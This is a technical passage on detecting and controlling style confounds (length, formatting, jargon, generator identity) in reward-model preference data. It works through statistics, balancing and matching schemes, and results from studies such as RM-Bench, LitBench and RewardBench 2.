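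Accuracy exceeded 99% when the profile contained only the relevant statements, but this is partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly in that setting. They also had models choose between a response with the right values in the wrong style and one with the wrong values in the right style. Without instructions about which mattered more, the models favored style over values by an average margin of 33 percentage points.

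Builders of preference data should separate prompts that request a style from prompts that don't, and balance style only in the second group. If responses with lists were rejected half the time on prompts that ask for a list, the reward model would learn to ignore the request.

### Counting features in chosen and rejected responses

After choosing the features, the builder can measure how much the existing labels favour each one. For a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a list, every pair falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented to match a real share.

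| | Rejected response has a list | Rejected response has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has a list | 900 | 393 |
| Chosen response has no list | 207 | 1,000 |

Only the 600 pairs in which exactly one response has a list are informative. In the other 1,900, the feature cancels out of the score difference, so under the Bradley-Terry loss they don't train the reward model to favour or penalize lists. Among the 600, the response with the list was chosen in 393, or 65.5%. Comparing overall rates would make the imbalance look milder, because 51.7% of chosen responses and 44.3% of rejected ones contain a list.

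Bharadwaj and colleagues found that share to be 65.5% in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. In pairs where only one response used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time.

To see what such a share could do to a reward model, imagine one that can detect only this feature. If responses with the feature win a share p of the differing pairs, the loss is lowest when the feature adds

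w = ln(p / (1 − p))

points to the score. That gives 0.64 points for lists and 0.18 for jargon. In a real reward model, the weight also depends on every other feature that varies with this one.

Detecting a small imbalance takes many pairs. With 500 pairs that differ on a feature, chance alone could shift an even split to anywhere from about 45.6% to 54.4%, so a share of 54.4% would be barely detectable as an imbalance.

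The count alone doesn't separate a confound from a real preference, but comparing it with counterfactual pairs can help. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed only the amount of jargon, people chose the version with more of it 20.9% of the time. The prompts and judges differed from Skywork's, so the comparison is loose, but the drop from 54.4% to 20.9% suggests that jargon in Skywork tends to accompany something people want, which makes it a good candidate for control. Lists won in both settings, so forcing them to lose half the time on every prompt would override a real preference.

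Counts from one dataset are a poor guide to another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three sets of human preferences encourage various traits, on a scale where zero means no encouragement. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref but 0.01 in PRISM. Politeness scored 0.15 in PRISM but 0.01 in data from chatbot arenas. Verbosity scored between 0.16 and 0.34 in all three. The builder should also make a separate table for each type of prompt within a dataset.

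### Standardized differences

Word counts and other features with many possible values don't fit into four cells. For these, medical researchers who compare treated and untreated patients use the standardized difference:

d = (mean among chosen − mean among rejected) / √((s²_chosen + s²_rejected) / 2),

where s² is the variance of the feature within each group. If chosen responses average 220 words, rejected ones average 200 and both groups have a standard deviation of 100, then d = 0.2. For a yes-or-no feature, the mean is the proportion p that have it and the variance is p(1 − p). The invented table above gives d = 0.15.

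*Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* explains that d has no units, so researchers can use it to compare features measured on different scales, and that, unlike a significance test, it does not depend on sample size. With 80,000 pairs, a difference of two words may be statistically significant, but the same difference may not be significant after the builder discards most of the data.

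Some researchers count anything above 0.10 as a meaningful imbalance, and others use 0.25. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers*, a medical application of the method, notes that no consensus exists. In the table, lists would count as imbalanced only under the 0.10 threshold.

Neither cut-off was designed for preference pairs, and both can miss a serious imbalance. Suppose every chosen response is 10 words longer than the rejected one, while lengths vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 200. Then d is 0.05, yet length predicts every label. The formula compares all chosen responses with all rejected ones, but a reward model compares two responses to the same prompt. A better measure for pairs is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In this example the differences don't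 vary, so the measure is infinite.

Chosen and rejected responses can also have the same average length but different distributions of length. If chosen responses are all of medium length and rejected ones are either very short or very long, both versions of d can be zero, and a neural network could still learn to favor medium-length responses. Comparing the variance in length between the two groups would reveal this pattern.

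### Predicting the label from style alone

Features that look harmless one at a time may predict the label well together. To test for this, the builder can train a classifier that sees nothing but style. For each pair, the builder puts the two responses in random order, subtracts the second one's features from the first one's, and fits

P(first response wins) = σ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + ...),

where each Δ is the difference in one feature and each w is a fitted weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score made only of style. Chatbot leaderboards use regressions of the same form to correct their rankings. The builder should measure accuracy on prompts that the classifier has not seen.

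In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. Their classifier used only the lengths of the descriptions and the names of the models that wrote them. On 1,625 pairs it scored 65.8 on weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy. A 7B language model trained to judge the text scored 66.5, and one that also received the video and its audio scored 66.8.

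Using length alone gave a score of only 56.1, while using the generators' names alone gave 65.5. Controlling for length therefore made little difference. On the 310 pairs of similar length, the classifier still scored 64.4 and the trained judges about 65.

The result proves that a judge can reach the usual score on this dataset without checking either description against the video, but not that the labels are bad. Suppose a stronger generator writes the better answer in every pair and the longer one in 80% of them. A rule that always picks the longer answer will be right 80% of the time, even if every labeller ignored length.

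The score also doesn't show what a trained reward model relies on. Yang and colleagues tested this separately on the 552 pairs in which people preferred a description from the generator that usually loses. The trained judges chose the usual winner's description in 63% to 80% of these pairs. Because a single annotator labelled each pair, some of these human preferences are probably labelling mistakes, which inflates the figures. But labelling mistakes would not explain why judges given the video gained almost nothing from it.

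Yang and colleagues also trained a judge whose score had to be nearly uncorrelated with length and with each generator's usual win rate. It scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. Either the judges had learned little except style, or the constraint had also removed quality that varies with style, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It's impossible to tell which from the labels alone. A builder who needs to know has to remove the correlation between style and quality, for example by collecting labels on pairs with the same style.

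The data can still be imbalanced when the score is low. The classifier uses only the features on its list, and a simple weighted sum misses effects that reverse between types of prompt. If responses with lists win 70% of the time in chat pairs and lose 70% of the time in an equal number of mathematics pairs, a classifier that isn't given the type of prompt will find no effect.

The score should also be compared with a full reward model's margin over chance. Always picking the longer response gets 56% of WebGPT pairs right, which is 6 points above chance and about half the margin of Singhal and colleagues' full reward model.

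### Training on the beginnings of responses

Deleting most of the text is another way to find out how much of a response the label depends on. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut every response in three preference datasets to a fixed fraction of its length, keeping the beginning. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2B on each version and tested it on RewardBench. The table shows overall accuracy in percent.

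| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 55.62 |

Deleting half of every response made almost no difference on two datasets and improved the result on the third. In a separate test on UltraFeedback's own labels, average accuracy was 88% with full responses and still 70.5% with only the first tenth of each.

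Skywork's total stayed stable even though its category scores changed greatly in opposite directions. With only the first 40% of each response, its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while its accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. For RLHFlow, keeping half the text raised reasoning accuracy from 59.8% to 83.7%. Changes this large make small differences in the totals hard to interpret. Larger reward models might also make better use of the second half of each response.

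The finding suggests a style bias but doesn't prove one. The opening of a response reveals its tone, formatting and often its generator, but it may also contain the answer. For example, most responses to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger give their verdict in the first sentence, so a reward model can correctly judge their substance from the opening alone. Cutting every response by the same fraction also preserves relative length, since a response twice as long as its rival stays twice as long. The study therefore can't rule out length as the signal.

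If a reward model trained on only the first tenth of each response predicts most labels, the dataset builder can read those openings to see whether the preferred and rejected ones differ in their answers or in their style. The result is most suspicious when the quality being judged appears late in the text, as with a proof that goes wrong in its last step.

### Finding features that nobody listed

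All these checks except truncation start from a list of features, so they cover only the features someone thought to list. Movva and colleagues' method doesn't need a list. It uses a language model to turn each response in a pair into an embedding, a long series of numbers that represents the response's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture how paired responses tend to differ. On average, about four are active per pair.

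Another language model describes each feature based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. Movva and colleagues keep a description only if it matches the feature's activity across 300 other pairs better than chance would explain. Finally, they use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes the win rate, with length held constant.

The steps before the regression need no labels, so a builder can run them before paying for any. They show which differences between responses the dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but obtained responses differently. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ mostly in content, so a reward model trained on them has fewer opportunities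 to learn style in place of substance.

Across seven datasets, the features recovered about two thirds of the predictive power of a full reward model. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusals lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered the win rate by 14 points. Some features had opposite effects in different datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF, so a builder who merges datasets may be combining contradictory labels.

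A list of features drawn up in advance would probably not have included sustainability, but in Community Alignment, responses that emphasized it lost by 34 points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators were politically in the centre or on the left. The labels were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them might score responses about sustainability lower even when the user asks about it. To prevent this, the builder needs to add prompts to which sustainability is relevant, because balancing the existing pairs would not help.

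Movva and colleagues also used a feature to find bad labels. On Chatbot Arena, voters often preferred an unsafe answer to a correct refusal. They reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, which raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere.

The method is poorly suited to questions with objectively correct answers, where the distinction between style and substance matters most. Movva and colleagues removed these questions because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The method also finds only correlations, so a feature it discovers may be a stand-in for something else. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tests for this experimentally. It proposes reasons for a trained reward model's choices and keeps a reason as a possible bias only if changing the relevant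 feature changes the score as predicted and the model's choice contradicts the human's.

An automatic search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in text data and applies it to the six parts of RewardBench 2. The search found differences in length and formatting that had not been specified in advance. But in the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. Either that part has no style cues, or it has cues that the search cannot express.

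## Matching and blocking response pairs

A builder who finds that length or lists predict the label can often fix the problem without rewriting any text, by changing which responses form a pair and which pairs stay in the dataset. The work goes in this order:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs, which leaves room to choose.
2. Measure the features to control in every response, such as words, list items and hedging phrases.
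3. Pair up responses whose difference on each feature is within a set tolerance, or that fall in the same bin.
4. Balance the direction of the differences that remain, so that the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter.
5. Randomize which response comes first wherever a judge sees the two side by side.

Matching doesn't require labels, so a builder can match response pairs before paying for labeling. The builder usually has to wait for the labels before balancing the direction.

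Presentation order affects only judges that compare two responses directly, since a Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately. Language models used as judges often favour one position, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) showed them every pair of short stories in both orders and averaged the results.

A builder can also specify the mix of styles when generating responses. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studies reward models trained on harmful preferences. Its instructions to the generator set a length and an amount of hedging for each batch, and both harmful training sets came out balanced on length and hedging.

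The tolerance determines how much data remains. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models of that name, shows that before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model. In a fifth of the pairs that compared a large model's response with a small model's, it was at least 564 tokens longer. The developers trained models with several caps on this difference, compared their scores and response lengths, and chose a cap of 100 tokens. They applied it only to chat and multi-turn conversations.

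### Balancing 1,000 pairs

Suppose a builder has 1,000 response pairs and knows which response in each pair is better. The better response is longer in 600 pairs, shorter in 200 and about equal in length in 200. Always picking the longer response is right in 600 of the 800 pairs that differ in length, or 75%. Keeping a random 200 of the 600 pairs where the better response is longer lowers this rule's accuracy to 50%. This discards 400 pairs and leaves 600.

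Wins by longer and shorter responses should be balanced at each size of length gap. If the longer winners are longer by 300 tokens and the shorter winners are shorter by 30, a large gap still reveals that the longer response won. Singhal and colleagues therefore balanced their data in bins of 10 tokens. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a coarser method, sampling separately from the pairs that the longer response won and those it lost.

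Balancing length does nothing for lists unless the two go together. Here are the same 1,000 pairs, sorted by both features:

| | Only the better answer has a list | Only the worse answer has a list | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 180 | 60 | 360 |
| Better answer is shorter | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| About equal length | 60 | 20 | 120 |

Cutting the first row to a third leaves 60, 20 and 120 pairs. Of the 600 pairs that remain in total, 240 have a list in exactly one answer, and that answer is the better one in 180 of them, so choosing the answer with the list is still right 75% of the time in these pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one feature can shift the pressure onto correlated features, so a reward model that can no longer use length to predict the better answer may even rely on lists more.

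To balance both features, the builder has to compare each cell with its mirror image. The mirror of "longer, with the only list" is "shorter, without the only list", so 180 pairs face 20, and the builder keeps 20 of each. Doing this for every cell leaves 560 pairs. In general, let d stand for the style differences in a pair, better answer minus worse. The requirement is

number of pairs with d = number of pairs with −d, for every d.

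Any rule that uses only style differences is then right half the time, because each pair it gets right has a mirror pair that it gets wrong.

Balancing the second feature removed only 40 more pairs, but the number of cells triples with each feature. Five features make 243 cells, and splitting those by ten types of prompt makes 2,430, more than there are pairs. Most cells then hold one pair or none, and a pair whose mirror cell is empty must be dropped. A builder can instead use wider bins, or balance only the features with the worst imbalance. A third option is to balance a single number, the score from a classifier that predicts the label from style alone, though this removes only the patterns the classifier has found. The builder keeps as many pairs where the winner scores one point higher as pairs where it scores one point lower.

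### What happens to the weight on length

Matching and balancing both stop length from predicting the label, but they produce different reward models. The toy reward model from earlier has weight a on quality and weight b on length. In perfectly matched pairs the lengths don't differ, so b drops out of the loss and training leaves it at its starting value. That value may not be zero. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, the base reward model's scores already had a correlation of 0.34 with length before the study trained it. Further training on matched pairs alone would presumably leave that leaning in place, and it would affect the scores as soon as a policy wrote responses of different lengths.

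Balanced pairs do differ in length, and in the simplest case the loss is lowest at b = 0, as in the earlier toy example.

Approximate matching falls between the two, and a small gap still teaches the reward model a preference if it is always in the same direction. Suppose every chosen response is one unit better and 0.1 units longer. If the weights on quality (a) and length (b) both start at zero, gradient descent raises b a tenth as fast as a. When the chosen response leads by two points, a is 1.98 and b is 0.198. A response ten units longer than the other then gains 1.98 points for length, as much as for a full unit of quality. A cap like Olmo 3's limits only the size of the gap, so the builder still has to check its direction.

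A reward model can learn to favor a feature that is unbalanced in its training pairs, as the control data in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* illustrates. The chosen response in these pairs was more polite, but it was also 29% longer and contained 37% more hedges. The correlation between the reward model's margin and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 in the base model to 0.26 after training on these pairs.

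Unlike balancing, matching still works when length sways the labellers. A dataset can use matched pairs where human judgement decides the label and balanced pairs of different lengths where a test or answer key decides it.

The answer key matters because balancing by discarding pairs can go wrong when labels are noisy. Suppose that in 800 pairs of unequal length, the longer response is truly better in 650 and the shorter in 150. The labellers don't care about length, and they pick the better response 90% of the time. The longer response wins 600 times, as before. The builder keeps a third of those wins:

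| | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is better | 585, cut to 195 | 65 |
| Shorter response is better | 15, cut to 5 | 135 |

The longer response now wins 200 times and loses 200 times, but the better response wins 75% of the time when it is longer and 96% of the time when it is shorter. A reward model that can recognise quality fits these data best by subtracting ln 3, or about 1.1 points, from the longer response's score. The labellers had no preference for shorter responses, so this penalty comes from discarding pairs according to their labels.

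Keeping a fraction f of the longer response's wins subtracts ln(1/f) from its log-odds of winning, whatever caused the imbalance. That correction is right if labeller bias caused the whole imbalance, but too large if quality caused part of it. In the second case, a reward model that can't detect quality would still end up with no weight on length, and real models probably end up between that and the negative weight the full overcorrection would produce. Singhal and colleagues measured small negative correlations between reward and length after balancing, −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, which fit this account, though other causes could produce them.

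The penalty disappears if the builder balances on verified quality. If the builder keeps 150 of the 650 pairs in which the longer response is truly better, the better response still wins 90% of the time in both groups.

### RM-Bench as a crossed design

A crossed design reaches balance without discarding pairs, because the builder produces the missing combinations. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used this design for testing in *RM-Bench*. They collected 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code, with a right and a wrong answer to each. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one of each, and checked the answers with answer keys and unit tests. For chat, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its right answers, and people checked the results.

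Each answer comes in the three styles described earlier: short, detailed plain text and detailed Markdown. Across the nine pairings, a preference for style alone earns nothing on average, yet it shows up clearly in the separate groups. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and three of the top 20 show how differently they can behave:

| Reward model | Right answer has richer style (%) | Styles match (%) | Wrong answer has richer style (%) | Average (%) |
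|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron (340B) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR (10.7B) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

These models date from 2024 and earlier, but the last row still shows how a test set with only adversarial pairings would reward overcorrection. SOLAR marks rich style down, as the first column shows, yet it would appear to resist style best, by 13 points, if we looked only at the pairs with a richly styled wrong answer.

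Style and correctness are not fully separated. In chat, the detailed plain answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong, and the Markdown versions average 423 and 489. The wrong answers are about 16% longer even where the styles are supposed to match, which lowers a reward model's accuracy if it favours length. In mathematics and code, the lengths are within about 3% of each other. The safety pairs have a different flaw. Where the right response is a refusal, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer, so knowing which model wrote a response is enough to tell whether it is the right one.

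RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the performance of policies trained on the same preference data, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With so few models, neither figure is statistically significant.

### Two datasets of creative writing

Controlling for length is harder to justify in creative writing because a story's extra length may well make it better. It is also harder to check because there is no answer key.

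LitBench balances its pairs by length. Fein, Russo and colleagues took stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a shared prompt, and used upvotes to pick the winner of each pair. They kept stories with at least 10 upvotes and pairs with a clear difference in votes. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that more time on the site can't explain its lead. The longer story won in 65.25% of the resulting pairs. To correct this, they sorted the pairs into 100 buckets by difference in length and pruned them until the distribution of differences was symmetric. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

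To test whether the pruning helped, LitBench trained a 1B reward model on 1.03 million pairs that respected the order of posting but weren't balanced for length. Its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it usually picked the longer story. The same model did better when trained on LitBench's far smaller set. The comparison favours the smaller set, because preferring longer stories can't raise accuracy on a length-balanced test set, and the larger set also lacked some of the other filters. The experiment is good evidence that balancing reduces reliance on length, but weaker evidence that the balanced model judges stories better.

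The best reward models trained on LitBench agreed with the upvotes 78% of the time, against 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge not trained on it. In a separate study of new stories written by GPT models, crowd workers preferred the story the reward model ranked highest to the one it ranked lowest by 57% to 41%.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the 1,200 English and 600 Chinese response pairs in WritingPreferenceBench as "length-matched". They had 20 language models write five responses each to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and trained annotators scored the responses from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

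Their own statistics don't support the description. In English, the chosen texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long chosen texts account for much of that gap, but the medians, 962 and 792, still differ by 21%. The standardized difference is 0.46 in English, above even the looser of the usual cut-offs, and about 0.25 in Chinese.

Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%, and Ying and colleagues conclude that such models collapse once grammar, facts and length no longer help them. But length could still have helped on these pairs. The average is also unreliable, because two of the four models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing is one model's score on the English pairs, and the other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%.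 A rule that always picks the longer text would be a useful baseline for all of these numbers.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and again calls them length-matched, but omits the statistics. Anyone who reuses a matched dataset should recompute the balance first, which takes minutes.

### Choosing among the eligible pairs

A length tolerance often leaves several eligible pairs per prompt. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested which to pick. They sampled eight responses per prompt, four from the model they wanted to train and four from other models, and had a 70B language model score each from 0 to 9. They then trained an 8B policy with DPO on different selections of pairs.

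Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 worked best. Their benchmark average was 1.3 points higher than that of pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points higher than that of pairs that differed by 4 or more. It also helped when both responses were good. With the same distribution of score gaps, selections in which the chosen response scored at least 8 beat those in which it scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.

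*Olmo 3* reports the opposite problem. When nearly all the generators were strong, the pairs had too little contrast and brought no gain over older data. Adding weak generators and always rejecting the worst response raised the average score from 55.4 to 57.4. The two findings are compatible if very small and very large gaps are both poor training signals, but they are in tension with length matching. Weak and strong models tend to write at different lengths, so a tight tolerance will often discard the pairs with the most contrast.

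The most striking result from He et al. concerns the source of the two responses in each pair. In all three selections below, half the responses came from the model being trained. The selections differed only in how those responses related to the label.

| Source of chosen responses | Source of rejected responses | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Either | Either | 29.4 |
| Model in training | Other models | 23.4 |
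| Other models | Model in training | 15.9 |

Before any preference training, the model averaged 16.9 on the same benchmarks, so the last selection made it slightly worse. He and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to recognise the source instead of the quality. In the last case, DPO also lowers the probability of everything the model would normally write, a problem that a separate reward model doesn't have. The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage would carry over to a reward model, but it does show why a dataset's overall mix of sources is the wrong thing to check. The label has to be independent of the generator, just as it does of length.

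### What length balancing costs

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, make the main case against balancing. They trained reward models from Vicuna 7B on WebGPT, with and without balancing in 10-token bins, and compared both with their own method, which adjusts the weight on length for each prompt.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Failures when the longer response won (%) | Failures when the shorter response won (%) |
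|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Length-balanced | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Balancing lowered overall accuracy by three points and more than doubled the failures on data that Bu and colleagues call "length-sensitive". They use the term for questions that need longer answers, but they applied it to every pair in which the longer response won, even if the question needed one sentence and the labeller was swayed by padding. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to fail more often on such pairs, whether or not the preference was justified.

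Accuracy drops for a similar reason. The longer response wins more often than not in WebGPT, so a model that favors longer responses scores higher on a test set drawn from it. Balancing does not lower accuracy when pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one count equally. On that measure, ordinary training gets 58.2% right, balanced training 59.2% and the prompt-dependent method 61.5%.

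The results for policies trained on these reward models are harder to dismiss. The starting model wrote 198 tokens on average. Ordinary training raised this to 261, while training with the balanced reward model cut it to 125. GPT-4o rated the balanced policy's answers better in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's better in 45%. Part of that gap may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. When Hu and colleagues compared a 7B model's answers with reference answers of similar length, the apparent gain from DPO shrank from 4.7 points to 3.2. But a policy that writes shorter answers than the starting model has probably learned a penalty on length, as one would expect from discarding pairs by noisy labels.

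Shorter answers aren't always worse. On Stack's technical questions, Singhal and colleagues found that balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, and training with that model shortened the policy's answers from 203 tokens to 148. The AI judges still preferred those answers to the ordinary policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced policy's answers only 44% of the time.

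One drawback of matching is that it leaves less data to train on, which adding pairs avoids. Singhal and colleagues also tried pairing a response with one written for a different prompt and labelling the unrelated one as worse. The unrelated response's length has little to do with its label, so the extra pairs weaken the correlation between length and preference. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35, while accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. On the other two datasets, the correlation also fell, and accuracy rose or held steady. However, these pairs are easy to tell apart and teach the reward model little beyond preferring responses that stay on topic.

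Blocking by type of prompt answers Bu and colleagues more directly. One of their examples is a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old, which they expect to need a longer answer. Another asks what gives garlic its spice, which needs only a sentence or two. A builder can sort prompts by how much detail they call for, balance length strictly among those that need only short answers, and let longer responses win more often among the rest. The sorting has to rely on the prompt alone, because sorting by which response won would reintroduce the length bias. Sorting by topic is too coarse, since both of these questions could come from the same forum.

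Bu and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward model instead of the data. Their model computes a quality score and a length score, then multiplies the latter by a weight that depends on the prompt. The resulting policy wrote 228 tokens on average and beat the ordinary policy by 37% to 28%. The gain in accuracy was less robust: with Llama 3 8B as the base model, the method scored 63.3%, against 64.5% for ordinary training.

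Olmo 3's cap on length differences is a simple form of blocking, since it exempted single-turn mathematics and code pairs. The model trained with the cap wrote much shorter answers, and the developers almost uniformly preferred them in informal tests. Its mathematics scores still fell, which suggests that brevity learned in chat spreads to other prompts. After the final stage of reinforcement learning, however, the capped model outperformed the uncapped one. The developers guess that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens that training allowed for each response.

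## Keeping the label independent of which model wrote the response

Length and lists are easy to control for because a program can count them. It is harder to control for which model wrote a response, because a reward model can detect this from patterns that nobody has listed. If a strong model writes most of the chosen responses and a weak one writes most of the rejected ones, the reward model can often predict the label just by identifying which model wrote each response.

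Suppose the strong model's response wins 90% of the pairs. A reward model that can detect only which model wrote a response fits these labels best by adding ln 9, or about 2.2 points, to the score of every response from the strong model, whether or not it is correct. This bonus doesn't help with best-of-N selection, because all the candidates come from one policy and would all receive it.

Classifiers can easily identify which model wrote a response. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to do this with high accuracy, and shuffling the words of each response barely lowered it. Much of the signal therefore lies in vocabulary, so matching responses on length or formatting doesn't remove it. On EmoPrefer, a dataset of emotion descriptions, a simple word-based classifier built by Yang and colleagues identified which of seven generators wrote a description 99.5%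 of the time. Every pair in the dataset compares two different generators, and the generators' win rates range from 32% to 79%, so knowing which generator wrote each description helps predict which one is preferred.

The same thing happens with video. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoVRBench* that the names of the two generators alone predict 74.1% of the human labels in GenAI-Bench, a set of comparisons between generated videos. They also paired videos with copies that had been cut into six segments and reordered. One reward model, PickScore, preferred a strong generator's video to a smaller generator's 89.6% of the time, but preferred the original to the reordered copy only 45% of the time. People preferred the original every time, so the pairs from different generators had greatly overstated how well PickScore judges videos.

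### Measuring sensitivity to a model's style

Fein and colleagues looked for this kind of sensitivity in the five reward models they had tested for length and hedging. They used 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The 4,800 responses came from 24 language models.

1. For each of ten language models m from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, compute how likely the model finds response y to prompt x, per byte of text: s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes(y).
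2. Subtract the median of the same quantity for the other nine models: Δs_m = s_m − median.
3. Compute the rank correlation between Δs_m and the reward over all 4,800 responses.

Dividing by bytes makes the ten models comparable, since they split text into tokens differently. The subtraction corrects for the high probability that every language model assigns to plain, predictable text. The result shows how much more probable the response is under model m than under the other models, which is a rough measure of how much it reads like m's own writing.

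The average absolute correlation was about 0.1 for each reward model, but some correlations, both positive and negative, were two to four times as large. Squaring the correlations suggests that resemblance to one model's style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and up to 14%.

| Reward model | Correlation for its own base model | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
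|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Gemma 2 9B) |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.21 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.12 (Llama 2 7B) |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.20 (Qwen 2.5 0.5B) |
| DeBERTa (2023) | not among the ten | 0.18 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | −0.23 (Gemma 2 9B) |

Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the style of the models that wrote their training data. The table only partly supports that explanation. All five reward models, including DeBERTa, favour text that resembles Qwen 2.5 7B's. But DeBERTa dates from 2023 and Qwen 2.5 from September 2024, so DeBERTa can't have learned Qwen 2.5's style from its training data. A simpler explanation is that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the more capable models on the panel, assigns relatively high probability to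 good responses.

As with length, a raw correlation can't separate bias from quality, because text in m's style may score higher for being better. Low scores for text that resembles Llama 2, an old and fairly weak model, may also be correct. The calculation also pools responses to different prompts, which Fein and colleagues themselves object to in measures of length bias. The correlation shows only that rewards vary with which model's writing a response resembles. Testing whether style or quality is responsible would require comparing responses of equal quality from different models.

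### Reward models and their base models

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two by comparing reward models with each other. They had eight language models respond to 977 prompts, and each reward model ranked the eight responses to each prompt. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than reward models built on other families did. The same held for Qwen and for Tulu, an open family that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama 3.1.

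Every reward model scored the same responses, so differences in quality between the eight models that wrote them largely cancel out. They don't cancel completely, because a reward model built on a model that is good at mathematics may identify good mathematics more reliably, and so correctly rank its own family's answers higher. In any case, the reward models favored their own families only slightly.

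Training data also affected the rankings. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses by a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models trained on the Skywork collection did. Reward models still favoured their base model when Malik and colleagues compared only those with the same training data. A builder who controls which models' responses go into the preference data can therefore expect to remove some of the favouritism, but not the part that comes from the base model.

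A shared lineage can also be useful. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models.

| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
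| Tulu 8B | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, or Tulu and Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

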